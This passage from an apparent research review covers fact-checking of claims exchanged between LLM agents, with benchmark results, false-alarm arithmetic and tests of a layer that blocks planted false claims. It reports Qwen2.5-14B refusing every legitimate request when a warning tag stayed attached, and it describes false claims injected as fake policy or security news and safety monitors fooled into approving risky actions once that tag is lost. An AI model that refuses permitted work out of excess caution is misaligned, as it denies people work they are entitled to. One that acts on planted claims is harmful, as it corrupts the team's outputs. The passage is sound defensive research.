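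A judge as strict as FEVER's annotators might return "not enough evidence" for the third claim. Chen and colleagues report a similar case with SkillCheck, an LLM agent given instructions drawn from the guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers. Without the instructions, the agent accepted the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas, based on estimates of 53% to 54%. That verdict matched the benchmark's label. SkillCheck required a statistic for the exact year, found none, and returned "not enough evidence".

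Search results rarely contradict a claim directly. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from chatbot answers with search results, which contradicted only nine of the claims and were inconclusive for another 135. VeriScore therefore merges the two groups into one label, "unsupported". That is good enough for grading a chatbot, but an agent that receives the label can't tell whether its source made a false claim or relied on information that isn't public, such as unpublished sales figures.

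The judge can be a small entailment model or a large language model. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and gives the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. HallDetect uses one with 435 million parameters, which needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. It cuts the source text into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, up to 31 in all, and compares the claim with every piece. The claim's score is

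Score(c) = max P(support | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c),

where c is the claim and each maximum runs over all the pieces k. If the strongest support for the football claim were 0.10 and the strongest contradiction 0.85, the claim would score −0.75. A claim that the source never touches on scores near zero. Since the score uses the strongest contradiction anywhere in the text, one misread pronoun can be enough to sink a true claim.

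A language model costs more to run but can reason about the evidence. FacTool prompts the model to give its reasoning before its verdict, while FActScore compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts. A guardian that made the same errors would let false claims through.

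The evidence on which kind of judge is better is mixed. Oukelmoun and colleagues found their entailment model steadier than language models of seven to nine billion parameters, but they had compressed those models to fit a home computer and tested no large ones. Metropolitansky and Larson compared an entailment model with GPT-4o on whether 80 extracted claims followed from their source text. GPT-4o disagreed with the researchers' labels five times, and the entailment model did so 12 or 32 times, depending on the setup. A small model seems reasonable where the evidence is short and explicit. The football claim probably needs a large one, because the judge has to infer that a 17-season baseball career leaves little time for another sport.

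This stage can restore some of the context lost in splitting. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, retrieves passages for each part, then rescores them against the full claim. A report of the December 1991 trade perfectly matches the "where" and "when" of the second sentence in the Lofton message, but it should score lower against the whole sentence because the report is about a baseball player.

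### Combining the verdicts

FActScore reports the share of claims that the source supports:

f = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims).

The Lofton message scores 3/4, or 75%. If the splitter had added "The University of Arizona exists" and "Cleveland is a city", the score would rise to 5/6, or 83%, even though the error would remain. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps this assumption. But someone choosing speakers for a sports event would care much more about Lofton's sport than his home town.

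HallDetect combines its scores so that one contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole text. If any claim scores zero or below, the text gets the maximum error score of 1. Otherwise, the error score is

1 − (Score₁ × Score₂ × … × Scoreₙ)^(1/n),

and HallDetect flags anything above 0.5. Suppose three claims score 0.9 and the football claim gets a weak 0.05, because the search found little either way. The error score is then 1 − (0.9³ × 0.05)^(1/4), or 0.56, and the checker flags the message. If the same claim sits among nine good ones, the error score drops to 0.33 and the message passes. Long messages can therefore still hide a poorly supported claim, although not a contradicted one.

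An agent usually needs to know which claim is wrong, and neither kind of total shows this. A guardian would do better to pass on each verdict with its evidence, so that the receiving agent can keep the claims about the hometown and the trade and drop the one about football.

### Letting an agent run the search

The early tools ran a fixed sequence of steps. Many checkers from 2025 and 2026 are themselves LLM agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last. OpenFC's model, for example, reads the claim and then searches, opens a page, or stops and returns a verdict. It is limited to 30 searches and page visits, and averages about nine. It uses four verdicts much like AVeriTeC's and ignores pages published after the claim.

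The hard part is deciding when to stop searching for evidence. Qwen3-8B, the model behind OpenFC, made only 2.28 searches and visits per claim before Wang and colleagues trained it for the task. Their training rewards correct verdicts and adds a small bonus for efficiency. Runs of three or fewer steps earn no bonus, so stopping that early brings no extra reward. For longer runs, the bonus halves with every two steps beyond the shortest correct run.

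Some of these agents also choose among tools. The one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can use web search, two scholarly search engines, or a program that runs code, over up to eight rounds. FacTool could already turn "30 / 3 = 10" into a line of Python and run it, but its developers had chosen the tool for each kind of task in advance. Choosing a tool for each claim suits agents' messages better, since a single message may cite a paper and report a calculation.

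More searching does not always help. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single keyword search with an agent that could ask for a second round of searching. The agent got six more verdicts right on 63 real-world claims and two fewer on 55 claims about climate. What the agent searches for may matter more. In SkillCheck, most of the improvement came from using the AFP instructions during the search, when they steered the agent towards transcripts and official records. Pasting in AFP's original guidelines helped very little.

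Checking claims this way takes time and money. With GPT-4o, SkillCheck needs 51 seconds and about seven cents per claim, so checking the four claims in the Lofton message in turn would take nearly three and a half minutes. GPT-4o mini brings the price for the whole message below two cents but is no faster. Fixed pipelines can be slow too. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that VeriScore extracted 23 claims from a typical answer of 14 sentences, made about 60 calls to models and search engines, and took around 100 seconds. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as its model.

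A faster version of VeriScore searches for each sentence as written, then has one trained model extract and judge all the claims in a single pass. It is 6.6 times as fast, but it missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave another 18% a different label. Because it searches before restoring any missing context, the query containing the false claim in the Lofton message would begin with "He". The checker would then depend on the search for the first sentence, which names Lofton, to return his profession.

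## How often checkers are right, and what their errors cost

A checker that takes most of a minute per claim is worth the wait only if its verdicts are usually right. Test scores vary widely even when nobody is trying to fool the checker, partly because some tests supply the evidence and others require the checker to find it.

### Real claims and retrieved evidence

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which seven teams' checkers judged 1,000 claims from 2024 that professional fact-checkers had written about. For each claim, the organisers supplied about 1,000 web addresses, nearly 600 of which led to readable text. The checkers had to use openly available models, run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. A checker earned a point only if its verdict was right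 and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the human annotators' evidence.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system, which scored 33.2% and took 54 seconds per claim. The runner-up scored 27.1% in 29 seconds, and the fastest entry scored 20.5% in 7 seconds. The winning system retrieves ten passages with their surrounding text, up to 60,000 characters, and the open model Qwen3-14B then writes out the evidence and the verdict in one call. With the commercial model GPT-4o instead, the system scored 26.9%, though its instructions had not been adapted to that model.

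The 33% score depends on evidence as well as verdicts, so more than a third of the verdicts may have been right. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that, counting verdicts alone, the runner-up was right 69.2% of the time on an earlier set of claims. That figure makes the system look better than it is, because a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 61% of the time. The 33% score is probably too low, since a checker can find good evidence that differs from the annotators'. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a winning score of 63% in the first competition, but the organisers have since changed how they score evidence, so the lower score doesn't mean that checkers have become worse.

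The checkers were weakest on numerical claims and on claims that the evidence could not settle. The winner scored 49% on quotations but 17% on numerical claims. It scored 10% where the right verdict was "not enough evidence", and no team did better. Human reviewers read a small sample of the evidence the checkers had retrieved. Where the reviewers judged it insufficient, the checkers had still returned "refuted" 41% of the time and "supported" 30% of the time. A guardian agent that did the same would block some claims and approve others without good grounds.

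The organisers had also made sure the collection contained the right evidence. A checker on the open web has no such guarantee. Simply searching for the claim turned up complete evidence for only six of a sample of 20 claims.

Chatbots with built-in web search have had mixed results. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on about 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates claims on a six-point scale. They scored the models by macro F1, an average over the six labels that reaches its maximum of 1 when a model gives each label to every claim that deserves it and to no others. Without search, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but two Gemini models did worse with it, probably because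 they rarely found useful sources. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the researchers gave it summaries of PolitiFact's own articles instead.

Those gains are weak evidence of how well models would check messages between agents. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and in about 45% of cases the GPT models with search linked to the article that had rated the claim. In both conditions, a model could often succeed by finding an answer that a journalist had already published. Newer models may well search better, but a claim in an agent's message may have no published fact-check for them to find.

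*Beyond Detection*, by Han, Ma and colleagues, tests ED2D, a system in which two teams of GPT-4o agents argue for and against a claim using evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of judge agents decides whether it is true. The test set, Snopes25, contains 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed between January and June 2025. GPT-4o's training had ended by then, which made it harder for the agents to rely on remembered verdicts. ED2D judged 77.9% of the claims correctly. It caught 203 of the 252 false claims and wrongly rejected 50 of the 196 true ones. It has no verdict for insufficient evidence, so it had to choose true or false even when Wikipedia did not help.

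Evidence raised a single GPT-4o model's accuracy from 60.0% to 69.4%, but the debate's only from 74.1% to 77.9%. But RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model that the researchers had trained to classify claims, scored 75.3% without evidence. A model may therefore be able to classify some claims from their topic or wording alone, which would make the claims in Snopes25 easier to check than plainly worded messages from other agents.

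### Current models with the evidence supplied

Tests of the newest models tend to supply the evidence, so the checker doesn't have to search for it. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets, pairs each claim with a document, and the checker decides whether the document supports the claim. This tests how well it judges faithfulness to a source, not truth. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

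Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 of these claims. It scored 73.8%, or 74.1% with more reasoning. Jev, a far cheaper commercial model that returns only a decision and a probability, scored 73.3%. Despite the similar scores, Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%, a difference that matters a good deal to a guardian agent.

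Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their product on a different and much larger part of the collection, with 29,320 claims. The product combines three models and scored 79.5%, level with the best published checkers. One of the three, an unnamed frontier model, scored 79.6% by itself on a sample of about 3,000 claims. It caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and rejected 20.3% of supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they have released its verdicts so that others can recompute the score. The five best published systems score within about a point of one another, which may mean that some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous claims.

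A single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary is especially hard to catch. One of the product's faster models caught 21 of 57 faulty claims about news articles when it read each summary whole. The full product caught 33, partly because it read longer summaries one sentence at a time. An agent's report on a long document is often a summary of this kind, so the result supports splitting messages before checking them.

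Newer models can also be too cautious. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 missed 16.55% of fake claims because it gave no definite verdict even though the evidence contradicted them, and only 0.22% because it invented something. The AVeriTeC checkers tended to make the opposite error, giving definite verdicts on thin evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims from chatbot answers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. In a message between agents, the direct answer is probably the part the receiver will act on.

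Judging a claim costs much less than finding evidence for it. When the documents were supplied, judging 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about five cents with Jev. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check machine-written news articles using web search. This cost an estimated average of 17.9 cents per article, about two-thirds of it for searching. At this rate, checking 1,000 messages of similar length would cost about $179.

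Do Rosario and Atef used Jev to check claims and sent only those with low confidence scores to Astra, the more expensive model. This cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims at about the same balanced accuracy. But the combination accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra alone, and sending randomly chosen claims to Astra worked about as well as using Jev's confidence.

### False alarms in a stream of messages

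Benchmarks probably contain far more false claims than ordinary messages do. In the second AVeriTeC competition, the correct verdict for 72% of claims was "refuted". Suppose instead that agents exchange 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and that a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It would catch 16 false claims and miss four. It would also flag 49 true claims, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags would be right.

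In general, if a share p of claims is false, and the checker flags a share c of false claims and a share a of true ones, the proportion of flags that are right is

p·c / [p·c + (1 − p)·a].

If 10% of claims were false, 80 of the same checker's 125 flags would be right. If 72% were false, as in AVeriTeC, nearly 98% of its flags would be right. A checker that looks reliable on a benchmark can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use. For half the flags to be right when 2% of claims are false, this checker would have to flag no more than about 1.6% of true claims.

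The assumed 5% is generous compared with the measured rates. The table applies those rates to the same 1,000 claims, treating "unsupported" as false.

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed checker | 80% | 5% | 16 of 65 |
| ED2D on Snopes25 | 80.6% | 25.5% | 16 of 266 |
| GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact | 77.2% | 18.1% | 15 of 193 |
| Unnamed frontier model on the LLM-AggreFact sample | 79.5% | 20.3% | 16 of 215 |

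Checkers would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday messages than on these benchmarks, because many of the benchmarks' true claims are ones that someone had doubted. But a message usually contains several claims. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of flagging each true claim, it has a 19% chance of flagging at least one in a message with four claims, all true.

Even the assumed checker would be useful. Of the 935 claims it lets through, four are false, or about one in 234, compared with one in 50 before checking. Whether this justifies 49 false alarms depends on what happens to flagged claims. Checking them again takes some time and money, whereas blocking them would lose the team one true claim in 20.

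A false alarm can do more damage when it comes with a persuasive explanation. Han and colleagues showed people ED2D's explanations for verdicts it had got wrong. These people judged 52% of true claims and 42% of false claims correctly, compared with 69% and 60% for people who saw no explanation. People who saw both ED2D's wrong explanation and Snopes's correct one scored 76% and 68%, which was better than with no explanation but worse than the 83% and 81% of people who saw only Snopes's. Agents may respond differently from people, but a guardian that gives persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts is a risk in either case.

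### The catch rate needed to stop a claim spreading

Missed claims are costlier in a team than on a benchmark because other agents may repeat them. In Xie and colleagues' model, a false claim grows when β·ρ(A), the chance that a message passes it on times the density of the connections, is greater than δ, the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. A checker that blocks a share c of the messages carrying the claim reduces β to (1 − c)·β. The claim then dies out if

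(1 − c)·β·ρ(A) < δ, or equivalently c > 1 − δ / [β·ρ(A)].

With the fitted values for five agents that all read one another (ρ(A) = 4, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025), the checker must block more than 1 − 0.025/1.48, or about 98%, of these messages. If it blocked only 80%, the claim's presence would still grow by about 27% per round at first and double in roughly three rounds.

Correcting agents that have already accepted the claim lowers the requirement considerably.

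| Chance that an agent drops the claim each round (δ) | Share of messages the checker must block |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 98.3% |
| 0.10 | 93.2% |
| 0.25 | 83.1% |
| 0.50 | 66.2% |
| 1.00 | 32.4% |

If later correction raises δ to 0.5, blocking about 66% is enough. Blocking 80% is enough if agents drop the claim about 30% of the time. But correction alone can't stop the spread in this model, because even if every agent dropped the claim after each round, new messages would convince agents faster than the claim disappeared.

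These figures illustrate how blocking and correction work together, but nobody has tested them on a live team with a fact-checker. They depend heavily on δ, which Xie and colleagues estimated by fitting their model to the spread they observed in test teams. For a team with a central coordinator, their best estimate of δ was zero, at which the formula would require the checker to block every message.

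### Errors that repeat and errors that agents share

The calculation also assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching the claim in every message. If that chance were 80%, a false claim would get past five checks in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. But a checker could get the same 80% score on a benchmark by always catching the same four-fifths of false claims and always missing the rest. In a team, it would stop most false claims at once, but the rest would spread as if there were no checker, because checking them again would not help.

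Real checkers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Their verdicts can vary on identical requests, as Pavlíček and colleagues found, but some causes of error, such as a missing source or a misleading name, will still be there on the next attempt. A study of automatic graders gives a rough idea of how much errors can repeat. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines programs that mark groups of answers from a model in training, and finds a correlation of 0.53 between their errors within a group. With k judgements and a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judgements is

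k / [1 + (k − 1)·r].

Eight judgements therefore give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation between judgements ranged from about zero for some kinds of answer to 0.66 for others. These numbers may not apply to checking claims, which is a different task from grading answers, but a developer can measure the correlation for a checker by running it repeatedly on reworded versions of each claim.

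A checker may also make the same errors as the agents it is supposed to protect. If it runs on the same model, it has the same gaps in what it learned in training and may misread a passage in the same way. Retrieval helps by bringing in outside evidence, but not if the checker finds the same page that misled the agents.

Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates how much a verifier's errors could matter, without running any agents. Nine agents vote on whether a claim is true. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share a problem, such as a flawed source, and each is wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 11.57% of all cases. Checking every answer with a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time in every situation would lower this to 2%. If the verifier instead always fails when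 the agents share a problem, and is wrong 2% of the time otherwise, the error rate is 11.80%, slightly worse than with no checking.

Using a different model for the checker is an obvious precaution. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev and Astra disagreed on 75 of the 495 claims, and Jev was right on 41 of those, so the two models make some different errors. But comparing their verdicts would not reveal the claims that both got wrong.

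For the same reason, agreement among the agents is weak grounds for skipping a check. In a harsher version of Krishnamaneni's calculation, where a shared problem makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, unanimous votes are wrong in 24% of cases, about twice the error rate across all votes.

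## Checking messages in transit and acting on the verdict

The guardian agent that Ju and colleagues proposed takes part in the conversation, so other agents may read a false claim before it objects. A checker can avoid this by holding each message until it reaches a verdict. Xie and colleagues built such a checker, which they call a governance layer, and ran it on live teams of agents in the fullest test so far of claim checking between agents. The software receives every outgoing message before the recipient does. It does not change the team's structure, so a developer could add it to an existing system.

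### How the message layer works

The layer splits each message into atomic claims and compares them with the claims in its record that it has already confirmed. The record stores who made each claim, when, and which other claims support or contradict it, so a person can later trace an error to its source. Unconfirmed claims go into the record too, but the layer doesn't use them to judge new ones.

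Suppose the record shows that a project's data is in a CSV file and that its code runs on version 1 of the pandas library. A planning agent writes to a programmer: "The data is in a CSV file with 40 columns, and the code runs on pandas 2." The layer labels the claim about the file green, because the record implies it. It labels the claim about pandas red, because the record contradicts it, and the claim about the number of columns yellow, because the record neither implies nor contradicts it.

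A small entailment model does this first comparison. Its worst mistake is to label a false claim green, because the claim then reaches the recipient and enters the record as confirmed, where it can make later true claims look like contradictions. Xie and colleagues tested the model by itself on labelled claims, most of them from real agent logs. It labelled 2.3% of the unsupported claims green, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These percentages imply only about 44 unsupported claims, so the small model made one such error and GPT-4o-mini made nine. A larger entailment model made none, but the researchers used the small one because their computing power was limited.

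Most claims in real agent logs are yellow, and the developer chooses one of three policies for them. Under the low-intervention policy, the layer forwards them tagged as uncertain. Under the balanced policy, it fully checks yellow claims from the most influential agents, such as one that combines the others' work, and only tags the rest. Under the strict policy, it fully checks every yellow claim. In a full check, the layer retrieves outside evidence and has a language model judge the claim. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle it.

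A single red claim stops the whole message. The layer returns the message to the sender with the rejected claims, the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite it. The new version goes through the same checks. To prevent an endless loop, the layer allows a fixed number of retries. After that, it removes any claims still red and delivers the rest, tagging any yellow claims as high-risk. The layer therefore has a defined behaviour for claims without evidence, which Schlichtkrull argued agents need.

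### Infection and safe completion

Xie and colleagues tested the layer with three frameworks (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph) on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. In each run, they inserted one false claim, using one of the three wordings from their attack experiments (a bare statement, company policy or urgent security news). They ran each combination of framework, task and wording 40 times per defence. They compared the layer's three modes, Speed, Balanced and Strict, with three other defences. In self-review, each agent checks its own message before sending it. AGrail, a tool by other researchers, checks messages against safety criteria and replaces unsafe ones with placeholder text. A control-flow guard checks whether agents hand work to one another along permitted routes.

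The percentages below are averages over the three tasks, and the last column gives the lowest and highest figure among them.

| Defence | Outputs free of the false claim | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 50,900–63,200 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 27,000–36,100 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 18,700–23,400 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,400–12,900 |
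| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 21,200–23,500 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 17,000–18,400 |

A run is a safe completion if the team finishes its task and the output is free of the false claim. The safe completion rate has to be read beside the infection rate, because a defence that deleted every message would prevent all infection but also keep the team from finishing its task. AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% of runs were safe completions. With the message layer, these two percentages are within two points of each other, so the layer rarely avoided infection by stopping the work.

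The token counts make AGrail and the control-flow guard look more efficient than they are, because they appear to cover only successful runs. On mathematics, about one in 19 AGrail runs was a safe completion, at 21,200 tokens each. If that figure included the failed runs, the average run would have used only about 1,100 tokens, far less than the 7,365 an undefended team used in a related test. With failed runs included, the number of tokens per safe completion must be much higher.

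Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Signed but Not Safe*, which tests ways to stop user requirements from changing as agents pass them on. One set of checks stopped every attack in the test but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. They therefore report both how often a team's decision breaks a requirement and how often it satisfies all of them.

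The averages in the table also include bare claims, which seldom spread even in undefended teams. Without those runs, 93% of outputs are clean under Strict, 90% under Balanced and 86% under Speed, but the share for self-review drops to 6%. The message layer therefore did nearly as well against disguised claims as it did on average, while self-review gave almost no protection.

Protection was weakest in LangGraph. When the false claim was presented as company policy, only 58.3% of LangGraph's outputs stayed clean in Speed mode. When it was presented as urgent security news, 76.7% stayed clean in each of the three modes. Results for individual tasks varied much more. In data analysis with the policy wording, 20% of outputs stayed clean in Speed mode and 97.5% in Strict mode. In general knowledge with the security wording, the figures were 82.5% in Speed mode and 45% in Strict mode. Differences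 this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 40 runs each.

Extra checking thus rescued one task and seems to have harmed another. Xie and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the way LangGraph coordinates agents and routes messages. Another possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a full check can wrongly confirm a false claim, which removes its warning tag and adds it to the trusted record. Anyone deploying the layer should measure each mode on their own tasks before assuming that the one that checks most is the safest.

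Xie and colleagues also fitted their spread model to some of these runs. In LangGraph, the estimated chance that a message passes the claim on fell from 0.42 without a defence to 0.07 with Speed and 0.04 with Strict. This kept the share of infected agents at the end of the task to 18% with Speed and 4% with Strict, compared with 80% without a defence. In the model, however, the claim would still spread, because agents that had accepted it almost never dropped it. The defences might therefore protect a team less well if its agents kept talking for much longer.

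### Detection without blocking

To find out which parts of the layer mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from the Strict mode.

| Version | Outputs free of the false claim | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Checks claims but never blocks or returns a message | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Checks whole messages, not atomic claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |

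Checking claims without blocking them used nearly five times as many tokens as no defence and prevented almost nothing. Even an accurate verdict can't protect the recipient if the message still arrives. This is a serious concern for developers who might run a fact-checker in the background and collect its warnings on a dashboard.

Ju and colleagues' guardian would do somewhat more than this by posting a correction that the other agents could read. This experiment didn't test whether they would act on it. A layer that holds the message doesn't depend on persuading the recipient, though the sender must still rewrite the message or lose the rejected claim.

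The 40% result for whole messages is further support for splitting them into atomic claims.

### How much of the protection came from retrieval?

Speed is almost certainly the low-intervention policy, since the other two modes are named after their policies. If so, it compares claims with the team's record, returns contradictions to the sender and tags the rest, without ever retrieving outside evidence. Speed raised the share of clean outputs to 89%, from 32% with self-review. The full checks in Strict added five points and used about 2.7 times as many tokens per safe completion. On average, most of the gain would therefore have come without retrieving outside evidence, which is what people usually mean by fact-checking.

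A team still needs evidence. A false claim turns red in Speed only if it contradicts something in the confirmed record. Without retrieval, the layer can confirm a new claim only if the record already implies it, so Speed depends heavily on what the record contains at the start. Someone has to supply the initial facts, and in many teams nobody will have written them down.

The full checks were also easier than they would be in practice. Xie and colleagues chose the false claims and built the knowledge base that supplied the evidence, and GPT-4o-mini judged the claims against it. A checker on the open web may not find the evidence, as often happened in the AVeriTeC competition, and it may find pages that an attacker has planted. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence that a team can enforce verdicts when reliable facts are available, but weak evidence that a checker could find those facts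 itself.

### Checking before the claim changes form

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports a second test on live agents. Four agents wrote financial reports in sequence: a researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer looked for inconsistencies. After the first step, Singh and Pawar altered two or three figures per question, introducing 346 errors across 140 reports. Most were amounts of money, changed by 15% to 40%.

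The checker was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values and accepted differences of up to 2%. It did no open retrieval and used no language model. Without it, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report, and 58.4% remained when it ran only at the end. When it ran after every handoff and reported the errors to the next agent, 16.2% remained.

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the checking method. Checking early does have a clear advantage. A wrong cost figure is easy to compare with a filing, but once the analyst has turned it into a growth rate and the writer has attributed the growth to supply problems, the original number may no longer be in the text. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the errors, compared with 51.7% after the analyst and 10.7% after the writer. All the checks together caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first alone.

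But the checks differed in more than timing. The final check could only flag errors, because no agent followed it to correct them, while the earlier checks passed corrections on. In a separate experiment, a similar program still detected 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output. Much of the difference between 58.4% and 16.2% may therefore come from acting on the verdict, as in Xie and colleagues' ablation. A fairer comparison would have let the final check send the report back.

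A correct verdict didn't always lead to a correct report. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the corrected one, which left a gap. The checker wrongly rejected a correct value in only one of the 266. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context instead of instructing the agent to replace the false one.

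Waiting for a check at every handoff is slow. Xie and colleagues' teams took 150 seconds per task with Speed and 215 with Strict, compared with 101 for self-review. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the wait by letting the next agents start while a check runs in the background. If the check changes the result substantially, the system discards the work that depended on the old result and repeats those steps. Across three sets of tasks, this cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49%. The checks used language models to review or compare answers and did not involve retrieval, but the method should also suit slow searches. It is unsafe for steps that the system can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

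Late corrections might also cause trouble of their own. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, represents an agent's error as a number e that changes each round according to

e(next) = a·e(now) − β·e(d rounds ago).

Here a is the share of the error that remains after the agents talk, β is the strength of the correction (not the β of the spread model), and d is the checker's delay. With a delay of one round and a between 0 and 1, errors eventually die out as long as β is below 1. With a delay of two rounds and agents that barely correct themselves (a close to 1), β has to stay below about 0.62. A stronger correction overshoots because it responds to a belief that the agent has since changed, and the error swings back and forth by growing amounts.

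It is unclear how well this describes text, since an agent told twice that Lofton played baseball can't overshoot the correct answer. Itkin's experiment with 400 factual questions couldn't establish whether a longer delay made errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. The simpler reason to check a message before delivery is that no recipient has read the claim yet.

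### Forwarding a claim as unverified

Under the Speed and Balanced policies, most uncertain claims reach the recipient with a tag, which has to stay attached through whatever the agents do with the message next. Hu (2026) tested this in *Silence Is Endorsement* with claims that someone had authorised a risky action, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A model acting as a safety monitor then decided whether to approve the action.

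The tag strongly affected some monitors. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions when the note marked the authorisation as unverified and 60% when it didn't. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% with the tag and 98% without it. Other models ignored the tag, including Mistral-7B, which approved everything in both cases.

Even with no attacker involved, ordinary processing often kept a note's claim but dropped the warning that it was unverified. Summarising a note removed the warning in 10% to 13% of outputs, and compressing notes for storage in an agent's memory removed it in 36% to 90%. When a note went through both steps, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the warning was intact.

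A tag that survives can also cause false alarms. In the same test, Qwen2.5-14B refused every legitimate request when the tag was intact. Hu mostly used small models and studied only claims about authorisation, so the exact rates may not apply to factual claims or stronger models. But a developer who chooses Speed should test what happens to its tags after several summaries.

Hu recommends storing a claim's status as structured data attached to the claim, because the next agent may rewrite a status expressed only in words. Xie and colleagues' layer already keeps such a status in its own record, where a summary can't erase it. If the layer recognises the claim in a later message, it can tag the claim again. However, the recipient still reads only the message, not this record.

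The record of confirmed claims also needs protection from tampering. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent listed the user's requirements and a program added a digital signature to the list, which reveals any later change. When an attacker altered the list on its way to other agents, teams with unsigned lists broke requirements 79 percentage points more often than teams with signed ones. But a signature can't reveal an error already in the list. With one model, a single hostile line in the original input raised the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 16.7% to 97.2%, even though the signatures were valid. Similarly, signing a record of confirmed claims wouldn't reveal a false claim that the fact-check had wrongly confirmed.

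### Choosing which claims to check

If a full check takes a minute and costs several cents, a team can't check everything. Xie and colleagues' Balanced mode concentrates its checks on influential agents. On average, it kept 93% of outputs clean, compared with 94% for Strict, and used a little over half as many tokens per safe completion. In the LangGraph data analysis, Balanced kept all outputs clean, while Speed kept only 20% clean.

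Ro and colleagues looked for the most vulnerable steps by introducing faults one at a time into more than 100 workflows and measuring how much each fault changed the final result. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later agent could repair them. Faults in the first step came next, followed by those in steps that combined many inputs. The number of agents that received a step's output made little difference. So when they can check only some steps, they check the last step, then the first, then those with the most inputs. This gave more accurate results than choosing steps at random or spacing the checks evenly.

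This order seems to conflict with Singh and Pawar's finding that the last check is almost useless. But their errors all entered after the first step and their final check could not correct anything, whereas Ro and colleagues introduced faults at every step and could revise the final answer. For a planted claim, an early check is probably more useful, since it catches the claim while it is still plainly stated and before others rely on it. A final check helps with errors that arise late, if someone can still fix the result.

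When several agents answer the same question, a team could instead check the answers on which the agents disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare this approach with random checks, using the simulated votes described earlier. In those simulations, nine agents are each normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share a problem, such as a flawed source.

If the shared problem makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, checking only votes of 5–4 and 6–3 covers about 26% of cases and reduces the overall error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random reduces it only to 9.06%. If the shared problem makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, random checking works better, leaving an error rate of 9.41%, compared with 9.98% for checking close votes.

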